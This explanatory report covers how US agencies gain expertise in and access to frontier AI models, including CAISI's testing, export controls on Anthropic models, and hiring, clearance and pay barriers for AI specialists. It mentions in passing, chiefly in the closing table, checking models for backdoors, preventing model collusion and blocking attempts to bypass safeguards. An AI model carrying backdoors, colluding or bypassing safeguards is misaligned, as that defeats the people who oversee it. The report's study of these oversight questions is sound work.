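# Government AI expertise and shared access to frontier models for security decisions

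## What do AI expertise and access mean in government, and which agencies have them?

Government AI expertise is the ability of public agencies to find out what an AI model can do and to act on what they learn. Security agencies care most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because dangerous skills such as breaking into computer networks tend to appear in them first. Private companies build these models and employ most of the people who know them well. To evaluate one, an agency therefore needs access as well as experts. The company has to let officials use the model, preferably before general release and with some safeguards switched off.

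An official may have to judge a model that few people in government can test. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that the United States has some capable federal teams, but that they are often small and overextended. It concluded that most of the relevant expertise is in industry, universities, research centers and nonprofit groups.

The government is making decisions about frontier models in the meantime. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The letter required a license before any export or transfer of two of these models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable to the public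 that week. It took both models offline to comply, and the Associated Press (2026) described the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. The government did not publish the order, as the legal journal Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders could not see what testing, if any, it was based on.

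### People, permission, means and a route

An agency in Lutnick's position needs four things: people who understand the models, permission to use them, the means to test them (which takes more than typing in questions), and a way to get the testers' findings to whoever decides in time to affect the decision. People who discuss a government's "AI capacity" usually treat these as one thing, though an agency can have any of them without the rest.

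Government AI experts need to know more than machine learning. Judging whether a model would help an attacker shut down a power company also requires knowledge of power companies and how intruders get into them. The US government's main unit for testing commercial models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST has written the unit's name as CAISSI since September 2026. Its staff includes software engineers, AI researchers, and specialists in cybersecurity, biological security and the science of measurement, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a page last updated on September 30, 2026.

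An agency needs the company's agreement to use an unreleased model, and CAISI gets its access through voluntary partnerships. The government's own rules must also allow access, and these can conflict with what agencies want. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" and to make its vendors do the same. By April the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos anyway, as Axios reported in *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

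The resources needed to test models include computing power, sets of tasks that testers can score, and isolated networks where a model can attack targets without doing harm. One CAISI team spends part of its time building infrastructure to run large evaluations quickly, because even thorough results are of little use after a decision has been made.

A route can fail even where the other three are in place. CAISI already had testers and models by October 2026. That month, a White House official complained of coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leadership closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information.

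The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that protects federal networks and helps banks, power plants and other critical infrastructure defend themselves, shows how much depends on having all four. In April 2026 Anthropic was holding back a new model, Mythos Preview, because it was so quick at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it to more than 40 organizations so that they could repair their own systems first. CISA was not among them, Axios reported in *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), although the NSA was using the model and Commerce was reportedly testing it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, but CISA could not run the model, so it could do little to check what it was told, even with its analysts, tools and standing contacts with infrastructure companies.

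Access alone would not have solved the problem, even if Anthropic had opened an account for CISA the next morning. The agency would also have needed staff who can tell a working exploit from one that only looks plausible, and an isolated network where they could measure what the model can do, not just ask it questions. The results would then have had to reach the agency's director in time to affect which flaws federal offices must patch first.

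### The US bodies that hold a share

No single American agency has all four. CAISI is the main agency for unclassified testing. Its mandate, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors. CAISI doesn't need a developer's consent to test a model whose weights (the numerical values used to run it) have been published, because anyone can download them. It has assessed several such Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June. CAISI's mandate doesn't let it block a release or require a developer to hand over a model.

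The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has both an intelligence and a defensive interest in AI models. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the NSA director responsible for deciding whether a model's hacking abilities pass a threshold set through classified tests. In August a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing program. The NSA can connect a model's behavior in tests with the activity of foreign hackers, which an unclassified unit cannot easily do. Because the work is secret, few people outside the agency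 can check its judgment.

CISA works on defense. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix a given flaw by a given date, but it can only try to persuade the private companies that run most of the country's infrastructure. By April 2026 it had lost more than a third of its workforce. Six weeks after Axios reported that it lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos, the June order made CISA responsible for helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The same order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, so CISA and the Treasury share responsibility for defensive work.

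The Energy Department's national laboratories have scientists who understand nuclear weapons and other hazardous technologies, as well as some of the government's most powerful computers. Ten of the laboratories were founding members of the TRAINS Taskforce, a CAISI-chaired interagency group that tests models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). The laboratories matter most when a realistic test requires secret knowledge, because only someone who knows how a weapon works can tell whether a model's advice on building one is dangerous or merely sounds dangerous. A later presidential order on AI for science directed the department to identify laboratory supercomputers and cloud-based training systems that could support this research, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI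 Science and Research*. Computers assigned to scientific research, such as materials science, do not automatically become available for safety tests.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promotes the use of data and AI across the armed forces and was a founding member of the taskforce. It is mainly a user of AI. Unlike CAISI's testing, its testing focuses more on whether a system is reliable enough for military work than on whether an outsider could use it to do damage.

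Two White House offices coordinate and advise but do not run their own test laboratories. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, oversees cyber policy across agencies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on technology. Both offices gained influence during 2026. In April, Cairncross was among the officials negotiating wider civilian access to Mythos, while the administration was shrinking CISA and shifting policy influence to his office. According to the report that Reuters relayed in October, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI around the time of those negotiations, and three of the unit's senior officials were now to move to the White House and report to them.

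CAISI formally reports to the director of NIST, who in November was also CAISI's acting head because it had no permanent one. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, two former officials said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings to suit the industry. Others expect a unit closer to the president to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen, because the move gives CAISI more direct access to decision-makers and also gives them influence over what it reports.

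On October 4, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal AI policy. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A CAISI tester with an alarming result in November 2026 could therefore report it through NIST to the commerce secretary, to Kratsios and Cairncross, or to Clayton. The published accounts do not establish which of them would act on it.

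The power to restrict a company lies with cabinet secretaries. Lutnick used export-control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology abroad, to limit who could use a model at all. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented and questioned whether the law gives the government that authority. The Pentagon used its power over its own suppliers. Neither power was designed for judging AI models, and the June order expressly declined to create one that was. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. CAISI and the export-control power sit in the same department, which ought to make it easy for test findings to reach the officials who decide on restrictions. The unpublished order leaves unclear whether any findings reached them in June.

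### From the talent deficit to CAISSI

Concern about government's shortage of AI specialists predates the current models. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress created in 2018, devoted *Chapter 6* of its final report (2021) to technical talent. The commission found an alarming deficit in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which it called "the greatest impediment to the U.S. being AI-ready by 2025." It also argued that government could not just manage projects and leave the technical work to contractors, because an agency that relies on contractors for all its digital expertise eventually understands the technology too poorly to decide what to buy without asking them. The same reasoning applies to safety, since an agency without testers has to rely on the developer's account of what a model can do.

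The Biden administration established the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023 to work on frontier models. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project wiki's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), and carried out a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart. In November 2024 it launched the TRAINS Taskforce, which drew on specialists from other agencies in subjects where the institute was too small to employ enough of its own.

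The Trump administration kept the institute but dropped "safety" from its name. In late May 2025 officials were still planning to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, as Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and an early draft of the announcement left its duties largely unchanged. In June Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The tasks set by the Commerce Department included assessing adversaries' AI systems and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The center thus took on a role in commercial and geopolitical competition while keeping its national-security tests.

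The president's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI seventeen more assignments, ranging from measurement science and voluntary standards to national-security evaluations and analysis of global AI competition. The assignments gave CAISI a much broader claim to be the government's center of AI expertise, but no powers over the companies whose models it was to evaluate.

The unit's latest name change, unlike the earlier one, stems from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial." He complained about the word at the launch of the Action Plan, and on September 29, 2026 he signed an order requiring the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI." *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces that campaign. By the next day NIST's careers page carried the new abbreviation.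 The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its published mandate closely follows the 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI." Older notices on NIST's website still use the earlier names, so anyone looking for the unit's record has to search under all three.

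## Why is it hard to hire AI specialists into security agencies?

To hire an AI specialist, a security agency has to find the right person, offer a salary within legal limits, and check their past and finances before sharing any secrets. This can take more than a year. Suppose the candidate is an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco who tests whether new models can break into computer networks. She is an American citizen, owns shares in her company, and would be glad to do the same work for the government. The rules and waiting times in this example are those of the federal hiring system in 2025 and 2026.

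### Finding the right person

Before an agency can hire an AI specialist, it has to work out that it needs one. In August 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a private discussion about government as an employer of AI talent. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) reports that some participants complained that agencies hire people to "do AI" without much direction and then steer them into general IT work. The group wanted agencies to define a project before the new employee arrives and to agree on common names for AI jobs.

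An engineer searching for work in "model evaluation" could easily miss an AI vacancy advertised under the title "IT specialist." Michael Boyce, who ran the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security under President Biden, urged agencies to stop using that title for AI jobs. He said in GovCIO's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent* that many AI candidates do not know what an IT specialist is, and he challenged his audience to find one on the careers page of a major technology company.

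If the engineer does apply, someone has to assess her skill. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), also from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that federal hiring managers may not know enough about AI to assess candidates quickly. They often judge skill by advanced degrees, but some of the best AI researchers have none. The engineer's strongest evidence may be the tests she built for unreleased models, and her employer won't let her show them to anyone.

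The Pentagon may already employ some of the AI specialists it is trying to recruit. Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021), of CSET and the nonprofit research organization MITRE, argued in *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* that the department had never defined AI talent consistently. Senior officials talked mostly about software developers and how industry outbid the department for them. Each armed service had its own way of finding people with AI skills. The methods included word of mouth, degrees, searchable lists of skills and, in one case, a machine-learning search of personnel files. They concluded that the department was failing to identify, value and use able people it already had.

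They based this on interviews with 31 experts and on federal personnel data for 12 civilian occupations from 2016 to 2020. Twenty-one of the interviewees came from the Army and the Air Force, and only one from the Space Force. No comparable public data existed for people in uniform. Their definition of AI talent was broad. The technical group included electrical, mechanical and aerospace engineers who could move into AI work with a little more training, and they counted program managers and buyers as part of the AI workforce.

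That definition makes sense for a department that wants to use AI in everything from maintenance to logistics. It is less helpful to an agency that needs someone to find out what an unreleased model can do, since an aerospace engineer with some extra training won't be ready to do that next month. The study's data also predate the current generation of models. Still, looking among existing staff first has an advantage, because those who already hold a clearance can skip the longest wait in the process.

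Nobody knows how many unidentified AI specialists already work in government. One participant in the CSET discussion estimated that they make up 20 percent of the government's AI talent. If that estimate is right, finding them all would increase the known AI workforce by a quarter, which would help but would not close the gap with industry.

In June 2026, five years after the CSET study, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* made much the same complaint, citing reports that the Pentagon could identify neither its AI-capable staff nor the posts that require AI skills. A few weeks earlier, the advocacy group had illustrated the problem with a hypothetical Navy technician who taught himself to program and built a tool that saved his command thousands of hours of work. No job code describes what he does. To move into a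 civilian AI post, he would have to leave the Navy, earn a degree and apply from outside, which could take more than a year.

### The pay ceiling

Federal pay rules can limit what an agency offers an AI engineer. Most federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of 10 steps each. According to the 2026 table from OPM, the federal personnel office, the top grade, GS-15, starts at $169,279 in Washington. The law caps pay on this scale at $197,200, so the last five steps of GS-15 all pay the same. The cap is the salary for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate scale for senior political officials, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms the amount.

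The median software engineer at AI companies earns more than $500,000 a year, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood that the America First Policy Institute published in March 2026. The brief takes the figure from Levels.fyi, which collects pay reports from employees. The top General Schedule salary is about 39 percent of that median, and few agencies would start an engineer there. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the industry totals usually include shares as well as salary.

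The pay gap is just as wide for beginners. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can't Attract & Keep It* describes a hypothetical data-science graduate with a $145,000 offer from a mid-sized technology company, plus equity and a signing bonus. The Pentagon job listing in the example offers $55,000 at grade GS-7, or 38 percent of the company's salary. The grade is realistic, because a young software engineer without a master's degree typically can't enter above GS-7, however good her work is.

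Private-sector recruiters doubt that federal pay can compete. Several whom the RAND Corporation interviewed for a study of the government's AI workforce agreed emphatically that it was too low, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. One said their company paid software engineers more than any GS-15 employee or member of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career managers, may legally earn. These recruiters know what companies pay, but they have less reason to know how many engineers would accept a lower salary for a different kind of work.

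Agencies can pay annual bonuses of up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with OPM's approval, according to Salvador and colleagues. On a salary of $197,200, a 25 percent bonus brings the total to $246,500. The larger bonus would add only $4,100 more, because total pay for employees on the General Schedule may not exceed the top of the Executive Schedule, which the authors put at $250,600. OPM can lift that limit for certain jobs through an exception called critical position pay. Without that exception, the best offer the engineer can get is about half of what the median software engineer earns at an AI company.

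### Three to six months to hire

Ordinary federal hiring is a competition with formal rules for ranking and selecting applicants. Congress has made exceptions for jobs that agencies struggle to fill, and the Office of Personnel Management has approved one of them, direct-hire authority, for technical AI jobs through 2028. These exceptions remove the formal ranking, but agencies still have to define the job, check that the exception covers it, and complete their reviews. The Institute for Law & AI found that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months.

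Understaffed personnel offices account for part of the delay. Experts told the institute that federal hiring teams are often short of people even before a crisis creates many new posts. Each agency also hires for itself, usually without knowing whom the others are pursuing. The NSA, CISA and an Energy Department laboratory could all be recruiting the same engineer while a fourth agency that needs her more urgently doesn't know about her.

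Candidates give up while they wait to be hired. In the CSET discussion, one participant said that many technologists were eager to work for the government, but that the time it takes to hire and onboard them was driving them away. Many in the room agreed that this was the crucial challenge. The graduate in the example from Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the government job, but she had student loans to repay and took the company's offer after hearing nothing for more than five weeks.

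The engineer from San Francisco has a salary, so she can wait more comfortably. But her employer has good reason to keep her, and can raise her pay or give her a more interesting project at any time in those months. Companies are especially unwilling to lose their security experts during a crisis, when an agency is most likely to call.

### Citizenship, clearance and past drug use

AI specialists need a security clearance for classified work, and only US citizens can get one. This excludes many of them. Noncitizens earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, according to White House figures cited by the Institute for Law & AI. Agencies can hire noncitizens for some jobs when they find no qualified American, and can sometimes grant them limited access to classified material. Neither arrangement gives them the ongoing access that a member of a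 classified testing team would need.

An engineer who is a citizen can be investigated for a security clearance. A Secret clearance covers information whose disclosure could seriously damage national security, and a Top Secret clearance covers information whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage. Some intelligence is also designated sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which requires separate approval. A model tester who wants to compare a model's behavior with what the NSA knows about foreign hackers would probably need a Top Secret clearance with SCI access.

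For a security clearance, investigators interview the candidate, her family and friends, her neighbors, and her present and past employers. The Institute for Law & AI found that a Secret clearance takes several months on average. Top Secret with SCI takes at least six months and often a year or more. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency more than $5,000, which is small next to an engineer's salary, but investigators' time is scarce.

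People who already hold a clearance may also have to wait when they move between agencies. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's clearances, but they interpret the standards differently, and the new agency can take weeks or months to recognize a clearance that is still valid. One expert told the institute that this happens even when the old clearance is at a higher level than the new job requires.

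An interim clearance can save several months. The agency first reviews the candidate's paperwork and, if it finds nothing worrying, lets her start before the full investigation ends. Some agencies use interim clearances much more than others, and some attach so many restrictions that the new employee can do little useful work.

Past drug use can hurt an applicant's chances even where it was legal under state law. Most states now allow marijuana in at least some circumstances, and a few have legalized certain psychedelics. Agencies share guidelines on drug use but apply them differently. Some tolerate almost none, while others disregard use that ended several years ago. An agency may grant a waiver to someone it badly needs, but the experts the institute consulted described no consistent standard for waivers, and getting one probably adds time. An engineer who used marijuana in California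 three years ago can't know in advance whether it will count against her. Some people in her position will decide not to apply, and agencies will have no record of them.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said on September 9, 2026 that about 250 recruits had passed screening and been through hiring but were still waiting for clearances, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives the same number. Earlier in the year, Andersen had announced plans to hire about 300 people, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026), which links to a report from March. Anyone who had been waiting for a clearance since the start of that hiring drive had waited about half a year by September.

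The queue of 250 recruits was large for an agency of CISA's size. Its workforce had fallen from nearly 3,400 to about 2,200 after cuts and departures, according to Representative James Walkinshaw, a critic of the cuts. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had told Congress in June that CISA needed 2,800. Adding all the recruits would bring the agency to only about 2,450, even assuming none were already in Walkinshaw's count.

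*CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) described the recruits as about to arrive. Two months later, Mullin could not tell a House committee how many fully onboarded employees the agency had, according to Walkinshaw's account of the hearing, relayed in Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026). The figure of 250 covers recruits for the whole agency, with priority for its operations, cybersecurity, infrastructure and emergency communications divisions. It is a count of people in the clearance queue and gives little indication of how many were AI specialists.

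The agency that runs most federal background checks has been trying to speed them up with AI. In June 2026 it said the technology was cutting checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). One official described an attempt to have AI make many very small decisions and pass the results to a person. If that works for whole investigations, it would remove the longest delay in the engineer's path. CISA's queue three months later suggests the gains had not yet reached everyone.

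### Company shares and later jobs

The engineer's shares may be harder to deal with than her past. Technology companies pay part of their salaries in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to employees who stay for a set time. A federal criminal law (18 U.S.C. § 208) forbids government employees to take a personal and substantial part in any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own or a spouse's financial interests. Under guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, those interests include stock units that the employee has not yet received as shares.

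Suppose her first assignment is to test her former employer's next model. If she finds a dangerous skill, the company may have to delay the release, and her shares may lose value. The law is meant for this situation, and the public has good reason to want it enforced, because even an honest tester with a large stake in the outcome may have no way to prove her honesty.

She has several options, each with a drawback. She can sell her shares and give up her stock units, which may be the most valuable part of her pay. She can keep both and avoid work that affects the company, but then she can't work on the models she knows best. Testing a close competitor's model could also be a conflict of interest. She can ask for a waiver, but ethics officials decide these case by case. The company could also hand over her stock units early so that she can sell them, but that might break another law, which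 bars outsiders from paying federal employees for their government work.

Hiring a specialist for a short term is easier in some ways. An agency can designate her a special government employee if it expects her to work no more than 130 days in a year. Her company may then continue to pay her salary, which reduces her pay cut. But Section 208 still applies to her in full, so she can't work on matters that would affect her employer. And few people would sell their shares for a four-month job.

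These rules mostly don't apply to contractors. An agency that hires the engineer through a contracting firm avoids much of the ethics review, though it still has to make sure the firm gains no unfair advantage in later contracts. It also has to keep enough experts of its own to check the contractor's work.

Some limits continue after she leaves government. Section 207 permanently bars her from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter in which she took a substantial part as an official, if the government is still a party to it or has a substantial interest in it. She could go back to her old company and build models, but if she had worked on an evaluation at CAISI, she could not argue the company's case to CAISI about that evaluation.

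The rule is fairly narrow, but cautious lawyers can read it broadly. According to the Institute for Law & AI, MIT's general counsel tells staff that substantial work on a matter as a special government employee will keep them from working on the same matter when they return. An AI company that read the law the same way might keep a returning engineer off the project she was hired for. She would want to know that before accepting a government job, but the agency may not be able to tell her because it doesn't know which matters she will work on.

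### How many models appear before she starts

After hiring and clearing a specialist, an agency normally takes a few weeks to give her a badge, a computer and accounts on the right networks. The total delay depends on whether the agency starts the clearance before or after it finishes hiring her.

Suppose an agency begins hiring an AI specialist on April 1, 2026. Anthropic started giving selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview that month, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, and announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that hiring takes three to six months and that a Top Secret clearance with SCI takes six to twelve months or more. To calculate the total time, we can count the "several months" for a Secret clearance as three to five months and the few weeks of onboarding as one month.

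The steps for Top Secret with SCI take 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 months at best and 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 months at the upper estimate if they happen one after another. If hiring and clearance start on the same day, only the slower of the two adds to the total, which falls to 6 + 1 = 7 months at best and 12 + 1 = 13 months at the upper estimate.

| Clearance needed | Hiring and clearance | Total wait | First day on the work | Anthropic releases since April 1 |
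|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hiring only | 4 to 7 months | August 1 to November 1, 2026 | 2 |
| Secret | In parallel | 4 to 7 months | August 1 to November 1, 2026 | 2 |
| Secret | In sequence | 7 to 12 months | November 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027 | 2 or 3 |
| Top Secret with SCI | In parallel | 7 to 13 months | November 1, 2026 to May 1, 2027 | 2 or 3 |
| Top Secret with SCI | In sequence | 10 to 19 months | February 1 to November 1, 2027 | At least 3 |

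The last column counts each announcement as one release and covers only Anthropic. The engineer misses all three releases on the slowest path, along with any that follow in most of 2027, and still misses the first two on the fastest path. CISA's recruits were on a path close to the sequential one, since the agency had already hired them when Andersen said they were waiting for clearances.

Starting hiring and the clearance investigation together saves three to six months for Top Secret with SCI. For a Secret clearance, it removes the extra delay, because hiring takes at least as long as the investigation. These are best cases, since an agency has to choose a candidate before it can sensibly pay for an investigation, and choosing one takes up some of those three to six months.

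Faster background checks would help more. If AI cut the entire clearance to one month, the sequential total would fall to between five and eight months, and hiring would become the main delay. She would then start between September 1 and December 1, after two or three of the releases. An interim clearance that saved three months would reduce the sequential total for Top Secret with SCI to between seven and sixteen months, if her agency let her do real work with it.

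If the specialist stays at her company until her clearance arrives, she keeps testing new models and may know more on her first day than she did when she applied. But the agency has to judge the models released in those months without her. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed his license requirement for Anthropic's models three days after the June release. No hiring path in the table would have brought in a new tester by then, even if hiring had started when Mythos Preview appeared in April.

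### Does pay decide the matter?

Many people in Washington think pay is the main problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to exempt AI specialists in national security from the normal pay caps, and argues that no new career track or recruiting program will be fully effective while the government pays far below market rates. This is hard to dispute for engineers at the leading companies. The Institute for Law & AI goes further and suggests that the pay gap may be too large for any financial incentive the government could offer them.

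Considerable evidence suggests that people want to work for the government anyway. The AI Talent Surge, a hiring drive under President Biden, brought in more than 200 AI technologists after October 2023, a White House official said at a summit, according to GovCIO. Tech Force, a recruiting program that the Trump administration announced in December 2025, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, Salvador and colleagues report. These people knew roughly what the government pays, as did the 250 recruits in CISA's queue, who had already gone through hiring.

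A large pool of applicants may not include the right people. Expressing interest takes a few minutes and involves no commitment. Neither figure shows how many applicants had tested a frontier model or built safeguards for one, and a security agency may need ten people with that experience more than ten thousand good programmers. The Talent Surge was also looking for economists, lawyers and product managers, according to the progress report *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*. Tech Force's first month followed a media campaign, when curiosity was probably at its highest.

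Agencies can offer some of what attracts AI specialists at little cost. GSA's *Recruiting AI talent*, part of a guide for federal agencies, says that government can't match private salaries and bonuses but can offer meaningful work and recognition. Participants in the CSET discussion largely agreed and added that government work can be more intellectually engaging than work elsewhere. A tester at the NSA, for example, can work with intelligence that no company has. But AI companies can also offer work that feels meaningful. Salvador and colleagues observe that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission and start-up atmosphere, and an engineer who cares about AI safety may believe that she can do more good by staying at an AI company.

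Working conditions may then put off people who were attracted by the mission. Only 47 percent of respondents to a federal employee survey agreed that their workplace meaningfully recognized differences in performance. Salvador and colleagues cite this as evidence that talented people think merit counts for little in government. They also blame diversity programs for driving away technical experts, but the sources they cite for that part of the argument are about prestige, age and recognition. The CSET participants described new employees who arrive full of ideas and lose heart in the bureaucracy. Fellowship programs that bring in technologists as a group seemed to help, and some participants recalled that nearly all the fellows in certain programs stayed beyond their first term.

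The effects of pay and hiring speed are also hard to separate. Several months of uncertainty are much harder on a graduate with loans than on a well-paid engineer. The ethics rules can make recruits lose shares worth much more than their cut in salary, and federal pay tables don't show that loss. A higher salary might persuade more people to put up with a long wait, and a quick answer might persuade some to accept a lower salary.

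Pay probably matters most before anyone applies, because it keeps many engineers at the leading companies from considering government. For those who do apply, delay looks like the bigger obstacle, since they have already accepted the lower salary. Higher pay would not have shortened the wait for security clearances for CISA's 250 recruits. Agencies could test this by recording when and why candidates withdraw. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Pentagon does not yet have comprehensive data even on which of its AI specialists leave or why.

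## What would bring specialists in faster?

An agency that needs an AI specialist this week can't wait for a hiring process that takes months. It can try to shorten the process, or it can hire and clear people in advance and call them when a crisis begins. The Institute for Law & AI calls the ability to bring outside experts into government within days or weeks "surge capacity". It argues for preparing in advance, partly because employing hundreds of permanent specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much, and those salaries would exceed government pay ceilings. The people with the most current knowledge also tend to still be working on the newest models, outside government.

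### Hiring routes that already exist

A hiring authority is a legal route for an agency to appoint someone, with its own rules on pay, duration and eligibility. The Institute for Law & AI identified three that let agencies skip the usual competition and bring people in only when they need them.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a university, nonprofit or federally funded research center can lend an employee to an agency for up to two years, with one extension of up to two more. They negotiate who pays the employee's salary. The lender can keep paying all of it, sometimes with a foundation's help, so the specialist may keep her usual income at no cost to the government. For-profit companies and independent researchers can't take part. This rules out the San Francisco engineer in the earlier example, who tests models at an AI company. If she moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates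 frontier models, METR could probably lend her after she had worked there for 90 days.

An IPA loan usually takes three to six months to arrange and can take a year. Lawyers on both sides have to agree on terms, and an agency has to certify that a new lender is eligible, which the agency can't do until it has a candidate. Later loans from the same lender go faster because the certification is permanent and other agencies can generally rely on it.

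Agencies can also appoint experts and consultants from anywhere, including AI companies. Experts may waive government pay and keep their company salaries. Those who accept government pay can earn no more than the base rate for the top step of grade GS-15, about $163,000 in 2025. If they work only occasionally, their appointments can continue indefinitely. But regulations forbid experts to do work that the agency's regular employees perform, or to fill in during staff shortages. CAISI already employs people to test models, so its reviewers might refuse to let outside experts join the same tests, or might limit them to advising. An agency without testers could use outside experts more freely, but it would have few people able to act on their findings.

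Agencies have used these appointments sparingly. The Federal Trade Commission had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal year 2021 and two in the two years before that, according to an audit that the institute cites. A sudden rise in appointments could overwhelm the officials who check that each role stays within the rules.

Schedule A is a set of OPM-approved exceptions to competitive hiring. One lets agencies fill any "critical hiring need" for 30 days, with a single 30-day extension. Others cover university faculty for up to 130 working days a year and exchange programs with industry for up to four years. The exception for critical needs lets people do an agency's ordinary work, so the engineer could test models alongside CAISI's own staff. But the government must pay her full General Schedule salary and can't share the cost with her employer or let her waive her pay. Hiring still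 tends to take weeks or months. Schedule A is the easiest of these routes to adapt, since OPM can add exceptions without asking Congress.

None of these routes speeds up a security clearance or exempts anyone from the conflict-of-interest rules. But an agency can use them before a crisis, hiring and clearing an expert and then keeping her on call with no regular hours.

Agencies also underuse faster hiring routes such as direct-hire authority. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* reports that about 30 percent of announcements for AI and related jobs used this authority during President Biden's AI Talent Surge. Agencies hired more than 150 people in the surge's first five months and reported that they required over 350 more to meet current needs.

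### Knowing whom to call

The simplest of the Institute for Law & AI's six proposals is for each agency to list the AI security experts it already employs, with their skills and clearances. The list would also show who could help in a crisis and who knows both AI and another field, such as biology. This would help the Pentagon, which has long had trouble finding its own AI specialists. The institute sorts experts into eight groups so that the lists can be compared.

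| Group | What these experts do |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Develop ways to understand, control and secure AI systems |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test models for dangerous skills and weaknesses, and examine them after an incident |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Study what happens when several models interact, and prevent collusion |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Adjust models, track their use of computing power, and roll them back or shut them down |
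| Adversarial defense | Protect systems and model weights from attack, and remove backdoors |
| Application-layer security | Protect AI products from malicious instructions and attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace where data came from and find contamination |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check security controls against official standards |

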